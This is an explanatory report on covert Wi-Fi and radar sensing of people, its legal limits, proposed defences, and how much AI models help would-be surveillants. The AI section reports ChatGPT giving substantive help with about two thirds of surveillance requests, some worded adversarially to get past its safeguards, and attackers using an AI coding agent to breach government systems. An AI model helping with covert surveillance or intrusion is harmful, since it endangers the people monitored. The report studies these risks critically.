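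Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also prohibited police from using AI to identify people remotely in public places in real time, with exceptions for purposes such as finding missing persons, preventing attacks and locating suspects in serious crimes. The Act's definition of remote biometric identification does not depend on cameras, and its preamble mentions gait and heart rate among the features that biometric identification may use. A working version of BFId in a railway station could therefore fall under the ban.

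The ban would not cover a radar that police use only to detect whether somebody is behind a door, because it identifies nobody and a private home is not a public place. National rules on searches apply instead. The ban also does not cover a company that identifies people for its own purposes, though the GDPR does. The AI Act exempts systems used solely for military or national security purposes. It also exempts private individuals who use AI for personal, non-professional activities, so it places no duties on someone who secretly monitors a neighbour as a user, though they may be breaking other laws.

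## Do the known countermeasures work?

Researchers have proposed defences at almost every stage of radio sensing, from shielded walls to a worn device that fakes a heartbeat. Complete shielding works, but it can cut off phone reception. The other defences have mostly worked in simulations or on research equipment, against attackers who did little to adapt. In October 2025, Todt and colleagues found "no promising approaches" to reducing the privacy risks of Wi-Fi sensing in the real world.

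Three papers from late 2025 are much more optimistic. In *Controlling Activity Leakage in Wi-Fi CSI Feedback*, Seif, Kludze and colleagues (2025) randomise BFI reports and describe "strong privacy guarantees with minimal degradation in beamforming performance". In *Sensing-Secure ISAC*, Han, Meng and Masouros (2025) design a signal that they say "effectively prevents" an eavesdropper from detecting a target. In *PrivyWave*, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) build a device that hides the wearer's heart rate, with what they call "cryptographic obfuscation guarantees". None of the three teams tested its defence on a working Wi-Fi network or against a model retrained on the protected signal.

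| Defence | What it protects | Who has to install it | Tested against a retrained model? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shielding | People inside, from equipment outside | Owner of the building | Unnecessary if no signal gets through | Building work, poor reception |
| Noise from the transmitter | CSI | Maker of the router or device | Unclear | New firmware, secret keys to manage |
| Reflecting surface | CSI | Householder | Unclear | An expensive panel, careful setup |
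| Less frequent feedback | BFI | Maker of the router | Yes, and it failed | Aiming with older information |
| Randomised feedback | BFI | Maker of every device | No | Weaker signal, lost data |
| Misleading waveform | Distances measured from network signals | Network operator | No | Lower data rate |
| Worn decoy | Heart rate | The person at risk | No | Carrying a pump and power supply |
| Encrypted feedback | BFI, from people outside the network | IEEE and device makers | No published test | Older devices may stop working |

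### Why retraining matters

An attacker who knows about a defence can train a new model on protected signals, so testing only the old model can make the defence look much better than it is. Let $Y$ be the protected signal and $g_0$ a model trained on unprotected signals. Then

$$P\big(g_0(Y)=\text{right person}\big) \;\le\; \max_g P\big(g(Y)=\text{right person}\big)$$

A test of the old model measures the left side, but the person at risk needs to know the right side, which is the accuracy of the best model anyone could build for the protected signal.

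BFId's results show that merely moving the Wi-Fi devices could look like a defence that cuts identification accuracy from 99.5% to under 5%. Retraining at the new viewpoint would restore almost all of that accuracy.

Todt and colleagues tested one simple defence, having access points request BFI less often. Their recordings contained about 40 reports per walk. They removed more and more of these at even intervals, training a new network each time. Accuracy fell only slightly, and they concluded that the defence appears ineffective. Each report contains 740 numbers about the channel, and they suggest that this spatial detail matters more for identification than frequent readings do.

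Thinning out the data hurt identification from CSI more. But a receiver can measure CSI from every transmission, so the only way to limit these measurements is to send less data, which slows the network.

### Shielding

A complete shield protects against every kind of radio sensing from outside, whether the attacker listens to Wi-Fi or transmits radar. It does not stop a router or other device inside the building from reporting on the people there. Sun and colleagues warn that shielding can weaken or suspend normal communication, because legitimate receivers lose the signal too.

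Small gaps greatly weaken shielding. If a wall lets through 0.1% of the power that reaches it, a loss of 30 decibels, an opening over 1% of its area lets through roughly another 1%, and the loss falls to about 20 decibels. A home with low-emissivity windows and plasterboard walls has a similar weakness, because the walls let through most of what the glass blocks.

Partial shielding also affects CSI and BFI differently. CSI measured outside a wall gets noisier as the signal weakens. A BFI report is a digital message, so any receiver that can decode it gets the same numbers as the access point. Seif and colleagues note that BFI therefore holds up much better over distance and through walls. A partial shield reduces the distance at which someone can pick up the reports, but doesn't make the decoded data less accurate.

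### Noise and changing reflections

A transmitter can make its signal misleading instead of blocking it. A receiver measures the channel by comparing a known training signal with the version that arrives. If the transmitter first distorts its signal by a secret factor $F(f)$, the receiver measures $H(f)F(f)$ instead of the true channel $H(f)$. Data still gets through because the receiver corrects for the combined effect, but only someone who knows $F$ can recover $H$, which contains the effects of people and furniture.

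*Wi-Fi as a Sensor*, Dimieva's bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compares this method with others drawn from 26 papers. Some of these methods use a separate device. Aegis adds low-power random noise, AntiSense transmits an altered copy of each Wi-Fi message when it detects activity, and PhyCloak tries to make the channel look constant while people move. Dimieva rates the information left after noise is added as "moderate" because an attacker can still detect presence and coarse motion. Noise may therefore hide a gesture but still let a burglar find out whether anyone is home.

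The thesis is a weak basis for judging how well these defences work. Its ratings are brief and qualitative, and they cover leakage, equipment and usability but not whether anyone retrained the attacker's model. Todt and colleagues note that researchers had built such defences only on software-defined radios (programmable research equipment) and had mainly tried to stop attackers locating people. They expect noise to slow the network, and they doubt that noise designed for CSI would work as well for BFI, since compression may remove some of it. Han and colleagues warn that some passive receivers may get around a scrambled training signal.

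*IRShield*, from 2022, changed the room's reflections without modifying the router. It used an intelligent reflecting surface, a panel of many small elements whose reflections software can alter. Changing them at random many times a second adds signal paths unrelated to anyone's movements. According to Dimieva, this significantly reduced an attacker's ability to detect motion or locate people, with a negligible effect on network speed.

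A resident could in principle install such a panel without help from the router's manufacturer. But Dimieva describes the panels as expensive, hard to calibrate and sensitive to the layout of the room. She again rates the remaining leakage as moderate. Three years after IRShield, Todt and colleagues still listed the need for extra hardware as one of the main obstacles to this approach.

*RF-Protect* creates reflections that look like people who aren't there. Dimieva rates its remaining leakage as high, because some of the real movement may still be visible among the false reflections. A decoy can be useful even when it fails to hide anyone, because a burglar who sees three people when there is only one would still be deterred.

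### Randomised feedback

Sun and colleagues found that existing defences had no formal privacy guarantees and might fail against attackers who knew about them. They recommended differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal. Seif and colleagues have since applied it to BFI.

A BFI report describes the channel as a list of angles, each rounded to the nearest of a fixed set of levels. In the new scheme, the device that sends the report chooses at random between the two levels on either side of the true angle. It picks the nearer one with probability

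$$p = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. Several of the paper's simulations use $\varepsilon = 0.1$, which makes the choice almost a coin toss (52.5% to 47.5%). The format of the report stays the same, so access points would not need to change.

Seif and colleagues simulated 1,000 trials, with different patterns of movement, in which an eavesdropper used the reports to work out whether a person was stationary, walking, jogging or running. The test used a related rule that replaced some of the angles with randomly chosen nearby levels. Random guessing would be wrong 75% of the time.

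| Chance of randomising an angle | Eavesdropper's error | Average signal strength, compared with perfect aim |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19% | 99% |
| 30% | Just over 50% | Over 75% |
| 100% | About 73% | About 54% |

The middle row is a reasonable compromise, but the eavesdropper is still right almost half the time. Randomising every angle gives stronger protection, but simulated packet loss then ranged from under 40% on connections with plenty of spare signal to over 90% on the most demanding ones. "Minimal degradation" therefore describes only the milder settings or connections that can tolerate a poorly aimed signal. Todt and colleagues had warned that inaccurate BFI would cause this kind of loss.

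The simulated eavesdropper calculated speed with a fixed formula and did not learn from the randomised reports. The simulation also placed the motion on the direct path between the device and the access point, as if the person were carrying the device. The simulation is therefore only indirect evidence about device-free sensing, and it did not test identification.

Adoption is another difficulty, because every phone, laptop and television in a home sends its own BFI reports, and a single listener can collect them all. A household with one old device would still broadcast unprotected BFI.

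### What differential privacy promises here

In its usual form, differential privacy ensures that a published statistic would look much the same whether or not any one person's data had been included. The definition compares two "neighbouring" inputs, $a$ and $a'$, and requires that for every possible output

$$P(\text{output} \mid a) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(\text{output} \mid a')$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, no output can be more than about 1.11 times as likely under one input as under the other. A formal guarantee like this is attractive because it holds whatever method the attacker uses, including a retrained model.

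The protection depends on which inputs count as neighbours. In the basic scheme, two angles are neighbours if they lie between the same two adjacent levels. One of the paper's simulated setups has 64 levels covering a full circle, so the levels are 5.6 degrees apart. The scheme guarantees that one report barely reveals where in a 5.6-degree interval the angle was, but not that it hides which interval the angle was in. A person walking across a room could easily move an angle through several intervals.

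Ordinary rounding already hides the angle's exact position to within half an interval. Seif and colleagues derive the average squared error of their scheme as

$$\frac{\Delta^2}{12}\left(4 - 3\,\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}\right)$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between levels. Without added privacy this is $\Delta^2/12$, and at maximum privacy it is four times as large. The basic scheme therefore at most doubles the typical rounding error.

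A second version can report any level in the whole range of angles, with probabilities that shrink with distance from the true angle. This satisfies the definition for every pair of angles, but $\varepsilon$ can be so large that the guarantee rules out almost nothing. In the paper's illustration, each extra step reduces the probability to 35% of its previous value. At that rate, on a circle of 64 levels, where opposite angles are 32 steps apart, one output could be $0.35^{-32}$, or about 400 trillion, times as likely under one angle as under the other.

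Both guarantees also apply to one report at a time. Seif and colleagues acknowledge that the privacy loss adds up across reports, but estimate that it grows only with the square root of their number and call it "well controlled". In their example, an eavesdropper collects 10,000 reports in ten seconds. By their rule, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 would grow a hundredfold to about 10, and the permitted ratio would rise from 1.11 to about 22,000. Real devices may report far less often (BFId collected about ten reports a second), but an eavesdropper could monitor someone at home for much longer than ten seconds.

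The scheme may still be useful, since the simulation suggests that the added randomness may hinder an attacker more than the formal guarantee requires. But the guarantee does not cover attempts to recognise a person or detect that someone is home. To cover these, the definition would have to treat whole recordings of different people, or of an empty and an occupied room, as neighbours, which would probably require much more noise.

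### Signals that create false targets

Han and colleagues address future networks that use one signal for both data and radar. Encrypting the data doesn't hide a target, because the information about the target is in the echo. Anyone who receives both the echo and the original transmission can compare them to learn about the target without decrypting the data.

Radar finds an object's distance by checking which delay makes the transmitted signal match the echo. The quality of the match depends on how much power the transmitter puts into each of its $N$ frequencies. Leaving aside the effect of the data, a signal with power $|w_n|^2$ at frequency $n$ matches a copy of itself delayed by $k$ steps with strength

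$$\Lambda(k) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} |w_n|^2 e^{2\pi i kn/N}$$

When every frequency has equal power, the terms cancel except at $k=0$, and each object produces a single peak. Giving extra power to evenly spaced frequencies creates more peaks, so each real object appears with ghosts at false distances. The authorised receiver knows the exact transmission, so it can remove the ghosts, but doing so amplifies some noise.

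In simulations, the eavesdropper needed an echo 10 to 100 times stronger to detect an object 100 metres away, while the authorised receiver needed one about 2 decibels, or 60%, stronger. With two objects, the eavesdropper's distance estimates were off by more than 100 metres. The eavesdropper did worse with a second way of processing the signal. Testing two methods is more than most of these studies did to represent an adaptable attacker, though both were fixed in advance.

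More convincing ghosts made the authorised receiver less sensitive and reduced the data rate. The simulated objects were tens of metres away and stationary or slow-moving, so the results are weak evidence about sensing inside a home. The paper did not test whether an eavesdropper could recognise someone's gait or tell that a room was occupied. Han and Masouros have applied for a related patent.

### Decoy heartbeats

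PrivyWave is meant to let a chosen sensor, such as a medical monitor, read a person's heart rate while hiding it from others. The wearer carries a small inflatable pad in a chest pocket. A pump makes the pad pulse at three false heart rates at once, so a sensor picks up four rates. The authorised sensor uses a secret key to identify the three decoys and filter them out. An eavesdropper who can't tell the four rates apart has a one-in-four chance of choosing the real one.

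Gao and colleagues prove that an attacker could improve on that chance by less than about one in 5,000. The proof assumes that the real heart rate and the decoys come from the same range and differ only in frequency. Experiments have to establish whether a real heartbeat and an air pump are that similar.

In the main experiment, 13 people sat about 30 centimetres from a millimetre-wave radar or a sound-based sensor. The researchers processed each recording twice, with and without the key, and compared the results with readings from a chest strap. They also recorded one person in other rooms and positions. The table gives the average error in beats per minute.

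| Test | Without the key | With the key |
|---|---|---|
| Radar, 13 people | 21.3 | 5.8 |
| Sound, 13 people | 42.0 | 9.7 |
| Radar, one person in an office | 9.4 | 3.6 |
| Radar, one person in a kitchen | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Radar, one person turned 30 degrees to one side | 3.3 | 5.0 |

This is the only one of the three optimistic papers with measurements on real people, and its average results are good. But the protection failed in the kitchen, where the unauthorised sensor was slightly more accurate than the authorised one. The same happened at one of the five angles, although readings there varied widely. The researchers did not establish why the kitchen was different. A wearer would have no way to tell that the device had stopped working.

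The eavesdropper in these tests used standard heart-rate algorithms and did not train on recordings of the device. Gao and colleagues argue that physical motion should confuse any kind of sensor, including Wi-Fi, but they tested only radar and sound, with participants sitting still. The device needs an external power source and is not designed to hide that someone is present or where they are. It also protects only people who already suspect they might be monitored.

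### Encrypting the reports

Encryption is the most direct way to protect BFI. Devices send their reports as ordinary digital messages, so the standard could require devices to encrypt them, as they already encrypt web pages and email. Properly encrypted reports look random without the key, so retraining a model on them would not help. The access point would still receive exact angles, so encryption, unlike added noise, would not make its beamforming less accurate.

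Todt and colleagues raise this option but say that it would require a change to the Wi-Fi standard and that older devices might be incompatible with the new version. Replacing those devices could take many years.

Encrypting BFI would also keep out only people who lack the network's credentials. That would help in a private home but much less in a café that prints its password on the menu. The internet provider and anyone who controls the router could still read the reports. CSI and radar would be unaffected, because a receiver gets those measurements from the radio wave itself. Encryption would block the easiest method for a stranger with a laptop and push attackers towards methods that require more skill or special equipment.

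### Why passive listening is hard to detect

Unlike a radar, a passive listener transmits no signal that could reveal it. According to Todt and colleagues, an attacker can record BFI without joining the network or knowing its password. The router therefore has no failed login or unfamiliar device to log.

Sun and colleagues describe several ways to search for a silent receiver. A detector can send a signal that makes the receiver's circuits give off a faint response. It can also look for the radio waves that leak from the oscillator inside many receivers. These searches don't disturb normal communication much, but the leaks are often weaker than the background noise.

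Finding a receiver would not prove that someone is using it for surveillance, since every phone and laptop contains one and a block of flats may have hundreds. A leaking oscillator shows that a radio is switched on, but not whether its owner is browsing the web or recording the neighbours. Todt and colleagues add that an attacker could take over a poorly secured device already in the building, such as a Wi-Fi coffee maker, leaving no unfamiliar equipment to find.

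### What a household can do now

The most useful step is to check whether the router has a motion-sensing feature, whether it is on, and who can see the results. Turning the feature off stops whoever controls the account from using the app to monitor movement, but it doesn't affect the beamforming feedback information (BFI) that devices transmit.

Changing the Wi-Fi password doesn't hide BFI either, since devices send it unencrypted on any network. A strong password and regular updates are still worthwhile, as is disconnecting gadgets that no longer receive updates, because these steps make it harder to take over a device inside the home.

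Connecting a television or desktop computer by cable and turning off its Wi-Fi removes one source of reports. The benefit is probably small, because BFId could identify people from a single viewpoint. Switching off the router at night stops its signals but not those from next door, and does not protect against radar. If the network goes quiet whenever the family leaves, a burglar could infer that the house is empty.

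Householders should be wary of products that promise to block Wi-Fi sensing. Covering one wall or window leaves the others open, and jamming radio signals is illegal in the United States. For most people, a strong password on any camera or video doorbell probably matters more.

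## Do general-purpose AI models help people build surveillance systems?

Most people who might want to monitor a neighbour through Wi-Fi couldn't build the system themselves, so the risk depends partly on how much of the work an AI model can do for them. In a 2026 study, ChatGPT gave substantive help with two thirds of surveillance requests. In the same year, a Wi-Fi sensing project written largely by AI agents received more than 70,000 bookmarks on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Both cases are weak evidence of assistance uplift, because the study didn't compare ChatGPT with a search engine, and the project's pose model for cheap hardware put only 3% of joints in the right place in the project's own test.

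### What ChatGPT answered

In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) sent 110 requests to ChatGPT's public website between 2 March and 17 May 2026. The site used the model OpenAI gave first-time visitors, but OpenAI did not disclose the version. Half the requests were in plain language, and half were worded to get around the model's safeguards.

| Requests | Number | Got substantive help |
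|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55 | 33 (60.0%) |
| Adversarial wording | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| All | 110 | 73 (66.4%) |

ChatGPT declined 22 of the plain requests, and eight of these succeeded when retried with adversarial wording. The gap between the first two rows is weak evidence that such wording works, because the two sets of requests asked for different things and a difference of seven answers could easily be due to chance.

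One person graded every answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 also graded them and agreed with the human 84.5% to 95.5% of the time, depending on the model and its instructions. The grading was fairly consistent, since two graders who each said "yes" to two thirds of the answers at random would agree about 55% of the time. A separate classifier that rejects vague or minimal answers counted 61.5% as fulfilling the request. Another, which scores how specific and convincing an answer is, gave an average of 38 out of 100. If the refusals scored close to zero, the helpful answers averaged a little under 60.

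The grading did not establish whether the advice was correct. An answer could count as substantive help even if the system it described would not work, and Hussain did not build any of the systems. To keep the answers comparable, the plain requests asked for only a paragraph or some code, which is much less than a person would need to build most of these systems.

Hussain developed the requests by trial and error against ChatGPT and says that the rates describe only this collection, so the 66% does not estimate how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. The collection's seven categories range from camera networks and online profiling to disinformation, and none is about device-free radio sensing.

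### Why an answer is not uplift

The share of requests a chatbot answers doesn't measure uplift, because the people it helps might have succeeded without it. Even a chatbot that refuses nine requests in ten could provide a lot of uplift if the tenth answer solved the problem that had stopped someone.

Hussain accepts that much of the information is probably already available, scattered across manuals and forums, but argues that ChatGPT adds risk by bringing it together, adapting it to the user's situation and answering follow-up questions. Hussain expects this to matter most for people with little skill and states with limited technical capacity, since a skilled surveillance engineer could probably manage without the help. The argument is plausible, but the study had no search-engine group to test it against, and Hussain leaves that comparison to future work.

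It is also unclear how many of the 73 answers ChatGPT should have refused, because the collection deliberately included requests that could be ordinary technical work. SocialHarmBench, a set of 585 requests by Pandey, Son and colleagues, avoids this problem by excluding requests that could plausibly be innocent. It covers 34 countries and seven subject areas, including surveillance and monitoring. According to Hussain, automatic classifiers score the answers, so the results show whether a model complied but not whether anyone could have used its answers.

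Leaving out ambiguous requests makes SocialHarmBench's refusal rates easier to interpret but less relevant to radio sensing, because almost every question someone would ask while building a Wi-Fi sensor could also come from an engineer designing a fall alarm. A model could refuse every request in the benchmark's surveillance section and still help with each step of a sensing project.

Refusals can be hard to score. In four cases, ChatGPT declined Hussain's request but supplied some code for a narrower or safer version of it. The human grader counted one of these responses as substantive help, but the automatic classifiers gave all four low scores.

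### What AI companies have reported

In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned China-linked accounts that were using ChatGPT for a surveillance project. According to Hussain, the operators were debugging code for a tool that would search social media for human rights demonstrations and send its findings to the Chinese authorities. They also used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and translate protest announcements.

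The report is good evidence that people building surveillance tools find ChatGPT useful. It is weaker evidence of uplift, because the operators already had code to debug and might have finished the tool without help. ChatGPT may mainly have saved them time, which could still matter to an organisation that builds many such tools.

A company can report only the misuse it notices. A request for help tracking dissidents is fairly easy to notice, but a question about removing noise from a Wi-Fi signal looks the same whether a student or a stalker asks it. Company reports would therefore probably miss most attempts at covert radio sensing, however common they were.

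### RuView's claims

RuView is an open-source project that aims to use inexpensive circuit boards to turn Wi-Fi signals into information about people. Reuven Cohen, a developer known online as rUv, maintains it. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the project's GitHub repository dates from June 2025 and had 71,261 stars a year later. Stars are one-click bookmarks, so they measure interest rather than use. Only 456 accounts had subscribed to the project's updates.

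AI agents seem to have written much of the code. Repo Explainer's *RuView*, an anonymous article, points to folders that organise specialised agents and to contributions from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in the project's history. The article is too uncritical to be good evidence of how well the system works, and it doesn't show how much of the code Cohen wrote by hand.

In June 2026 the project's page said "See through walls with WiFi" and claimed that the system could detect and count people through walls, measure their breathing and heart rate, recognise falls and estimate the positions of 17 points on the body. The August version also lists possible uses, from care homes and shops to the military. It describes border monitoring as "covert" and says that sensing without cameras avoids privacy regulations. That last claim is wrong at least in Europe, where data protection law isn't limited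 to cameras.

CyberInsider, a security news site, linked a surge in RuView's popularity to social media posts with hundreds of thousands of views. The site began its report by saying that the project was "demonstrating" detection through walls, though it later mentioned that some of the demos used simulated data.

### The random data

In early 2026, a critic using the name Deletexiumu called the RuView project a scam. CNX Software's *RuView project leverages ESP32 nodes for WiFi-based presence detection, pose estimation*, published on 26 March, recounts the dispute. The code at the time filled several variables with random numbers. The critic also found no trained model, training scripts, dataset or evaluation code, so nobody could have checked the pose estimation claims.

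According to Agentpedia, a software guide, Cohen responded on 3 March that the project rested on published physics, real firmware and proofs that users could run themselves. The point about physics is fair, since other teams have shown that Wi-Fi can detect people. Developers often use made-up data while they build the rest of a program. A project that does this has to label the data clearly, because someone watching a skeleton move on a screen can't tell whether it comes from a radio or a random number generator.

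CNX Software checked the file that was supposed to extract the Wi-Fi measurements and found that the random values were gone. It suggested that the critic's analysis, which was itself AI-powered, may have covered only an early version. It thought some of the claims were probably exaggerated, but that "nothing points to the project being completely useless".

### What the project says now

By August 2026 RuView's page was much more candid, and most of the evidence against its earlier claims now comes from the project itself.

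| Capability | What the August page reports |
|---|---|
| Presence | The project has withdrawn its figure of 100% |
| Pose, on its own hardware | 3.0% of joints correct (PCK@20), against a target of at least 35% |
| Pose, on a public dataset | 82.7% of joints correct with a random split, about 64% on people absent from training |
| Identity | The project does not claim to name people, and could not separate two people by heartbeat and breathing alone |

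The 100% score came from a recording in which the right answer never changed, so a program that always gave that answer would have scored 100% without using the signal.

The project replaced it with a figure of 82.3%, which measures how often the model treats moments close together in a recording as more alike than moments far apart. Guessing would score 50%, and the unprocessed signal scores 66.4%. The new figure isn't a detection rate either. RuView's model card, a description published with the model, says that it does not measure how well the system detects presence. Measuring that would take labelled data from several rooms, which the project did not have, and the recording came from only one. The main page still lists 82.3% beside presence detection.

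The skeleton has similar problems. In August, the pose model for RuView's own hardware was not yet connected to the live system, which instead displayed a standard skeleton with its confidence set to zero. In one demo that combines Wi-Fi with a webcam, the true pose comes from the webcam. The page now explains all this, but the pose entry in June's feature table had no such warning.

### What users found

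User reports are mixed. CNX Software found some reports on GitHub but no video demonstration on YouTube, "only people *talking* about it". Repo Explainer mentions positive results from people with the right equipment but gives no measurements.

Agentpedia did not try to reproduce the project's results, but it describes complaints about crashes and missing data from some sensors. These complaints suggest that people were running the software on real equipment, which counts against the charge that the whole project was fake. Other people said they could not reproduce the project's results. A GitHub complaint titled "looks like a scam project" was closed without action.

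Although RuView had 71,000 stars, one owner of several suitable boards, who had already written code to read the Wi-Fi signal, wanted to hear from other users before spending a week setting it up. The owner's post on a home automation forum was titled *Has anyone actually gotten RuView (WiFi DensePose) to work in real world?* None of these accounts includes an independent measurement of accuracy, so they can't show how well even the simpler functions work.

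### Plausible software and a working sensor

RuView's page advertised 1,463 passed tests in June. The project also offers a proof that feeds a fixed reference signal through the software and checks that the output matches a stored result. Checks like these are useful for catching programming errors. But the proof can't show that the output is accurate for a real person in a room, because output can be consistent and still wrong, like the reading on a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees.

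The two pose results come from very different tasks. The public dataset, MM-Fi, already includes the positions of people's joints, so an AI agent can train a model, score it and try again entirely on a computer. The project reports a score of 82.7%, compared with 72.3% for an earlier method on the same test.

On RuView's own hardware, the score was 3.0% on 217 test samples. The two models used different equipment, so the gap doesn't measure how much accuracy a single model would lose in a new place. The project says the signal from a single-antenna board lacks the fine spatial detail that pose estimation needs, and more code can't recover information the board didn't record.

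Software faults were easier to fix. In June the live system could not load the project's published model, but by August it could. RuView's page warns that loading the model does not show that its pose estimates are accurate.

### What AI agents can and can't do

| Part of the work | What an AI agent can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Write and repair most of it | Finding faults that appear only on real equipment |
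| Literature | Find published methods and try them on public data | Judging whether they suit the building |
| Tuning | Try many versions against an automatic score | Recordings with known answers to score against |
| Hardware | Write software for it and explain it | Obtaining it and placing it where the signal is good enough |
| Checking | Write tests and calculate error rates | Finding out who was in the room and what they were doing |

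UC San Diego's *How do I evaluate whether an RF sensing idea will work* lists the problems that usually defeat radio sensing in practice: geometry, calibration, interference, drift and failure to generalise. These all depend on the place and the equipment, and the list is close to the right-hand column. The page recommends starting with the simplest experiment that could prove the idea wrong. Someone sensing covertly would struggle to do that, because they usually can't see into the room to learn when the system is wrong.

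Evidence that AI models are good at hacking is a poor guide to how well they would build a sensor. Hussain cites a report that attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into Mexican government systems and take data on more than 100 million people. But an agent attacking a computer quickly finds out whether an attempt has worked, because it either gains access or doesn't. An agent building a Wi-Fi sensor gets no such feedback.

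The division is least clear for tuning, since an agent could in principle adapt a model to a new room by itself. In the CSI-Agent experiments, however, the language model did only slightly better than a fixed rule, and it still needed labelled examples from the new setting.

Missing data and equipment are a much bigger problem for pose detection and identification than for simple motion detection. CNX Software notes that RuView's presence, motion and breathing functions should work without a neural network, so they need no training data from the site. An AI agent could probably help a beginner get a motion detector working. But the maker of the boards demonstrated basic Wi-Fi sensing in 2022, and some home routers now include it, so the agent's help might add little.

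RuView is only one project, and its cheap hardware may have limited it more than its AI agents did. A radio engineer with better equipment and a furnished test room might get far more from the same agents, but would also need the least help.

### How quickly these findings date

OpenAI did not identify the model used in Hussain's study, so nobody can be confident of repeating the study on the same one. Safeguards also change. During the pilot, ChatGPT often refused requests that used well-known tricks from earlier research. Hussain expects some of the study's own requests to stop working too, and would welcome that as a sign of better safety.

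A newer model might refuse more requests but give better answers to the rest, so a determined user could get more help from it than from an older model. Evaluators can track refusals across models with a fixed set of requests, but they would have to test the answers to find out whether those had become more useful.

RuView changed just as fast. The random values that critics found early in the year were gone from the file by late March, and the fault that stopped the live system from loading its model disappeared between June and August. A February assessment of the project would be unfair now, and the 3.0% figure may also be out of date. The need for recordings from the site will probably last longer, because a more capable chatbot does not give its user access to someone else's home.

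## How can uplift in sensing be measured?

Neither Hussain's study of ChatGPT nor the RuView project had a comparison group, so neither could show how much AI adds. Measuring assistance uplift requires a trial with volunteers, while measuring sensing uplift requires only recordings. Both tests are easier to run safely for radio sensing than for biological weapons, because people can agree to have their own homes sensed. Yet all nine published tests listed in Vaccaro and colleagues' review were about hacking or biological and other weapons.

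### People alone, AI alone and both together

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend setting the same task under three conditions. Some people work alone with ordinary tools, the AI system works by itself, and other people work with the AI. Two ratios then compare the success rates:

$$U = \frac{\text{people with AI}}{\text{people alone}} \qquad S = \frac{\text{people with AI}}{\max(\text{people alone},\ \text{AI alone})}$$

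$U$ is the uplift ratio, and a value of 1 means the AI made no difference. $S$ measures synergy and exceeds 1 only when people with AI do better than either people or the AI alone.

Suppose researchers rent a flat whose occupants have agreed to a test, and ask beginners to build a system that uses Wi-Fi to detect whether anyone is home. They install the same equipment every time, so that an AI agent can also attempt the task by itself. A coin toss decides whether the flat is occupied in each of 20 test periods, and a system passes if it is right in at least 18. A system that guessed at random, or always answered "occupied", would pass about once in 5,000 attempts.

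Suppose 10% of beginners pass alone, 25% of the AI's solo attempts pass, and 30% of beginners pass with the AI. Then $U = 30/10 = 3$ and $S = 30/25 = 1.2$. The gain is 20 percentage points, and most of it comes from the AI, since a quarter of its attempts work when the user supplies only the request.

People with AI can also do worse than the AI alone. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), beginners answered hard biology questions with and without AI. On one molecular biology test, beginners with AI scored 0.253 and the best model scored 0.492 by itself, so $S$ was only about 0.5. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, beginners with AI scored higher than the best model, 0.278 to 0.211. When $S$ is below 1, $U$ understates the risk, because users could do better by following the model, and they may learn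 to do so even if no new model is released.

### How many people a trial needs

A small trial can easily miss a real effect. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend 95% power, which means a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters, at the 5% significance level, which means a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. If the success rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

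$$n = \frac{(1.96+1.645)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

For 10% and 30%, this gives $13.0 \times 0.30/0.04 \approx 97.5$, or 98 people per group. Even with groups of that size, the estimate of $U$ would be rough. If 10 of 98 people passed alone and 29 of 98 passed with AI, the 95% confidence interval for $U$ would run from about 1.5 to 5.6.

Synergy, where beginners using the AI do better than the AI alone, is much harder to establish. Distinguishing a 30% success rate for beginners with the AI from 25% for the AI alone would take about 2,070 attempts in each group. The AI can repeat the task many times, but even with unlimited AI attempts, the researchers would need about 1,090 people to work with it. A trial of 98 per group could therefore show that the AI helps beginners, but it would be too small to detect this synergy.

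*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims, because false positives set a bad precedent in a young field. At that level, the flat trial would need 149 people per group. The right level depends on how the result will be used. A developer deciding whether to add a safeguard can reasonably act on weaker evidence than a scientist needs to announce a discovery.

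The calculation also depends on guessing the success rates in advance. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 153 beginners could complete a sequence of biology tasks in a laboratory over eight weeks. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but 5 of 76 people succeeded without AI (6.6%) and 4 of 77 with it (5.2%).

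That makes $U$ 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If one more person with AI had succeeded and one fewer without it, $U$ would have been 1.23. The trial is weak evidence that AI was useless, since it is also compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate. Finding "no significant difference" is therefore not enough to show safety. The trial is better evidence against a fivefold increase, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of an effect large enough to cause concern. They recommend testing for safety in this way, by choosing a limit beforehand and checking that the uplift falls below it.

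### When the ratio misleads

The same $U$ can describe very different changes in risk, as these invented results show.

| People alone | People with AI | $U$ | Gain | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 3 | 2 points | 1,267 |
| 10% | 30% | 3 | 20 points | 98 |
| 60% | 90% | 1.5 | 30 points | 48 |

If 1,000 people tried each task, AI would add 20 successes in the top row, 200 in the middle row and 300 in the bottom row, where the ratio $U$ is lowest. When 60% of people succeed without AI, $U$ can't exceed 1.67 because success rates can't exceed 100%. A rule that required $U$ to reach 5 would therefore never apply to a task this easy. Basic motion detection may well be such a task. Beginners trying to identify someone from Wi-Fi would probably have a success rate near zero without AI, so two or three successes with it can produce a very large ratio.

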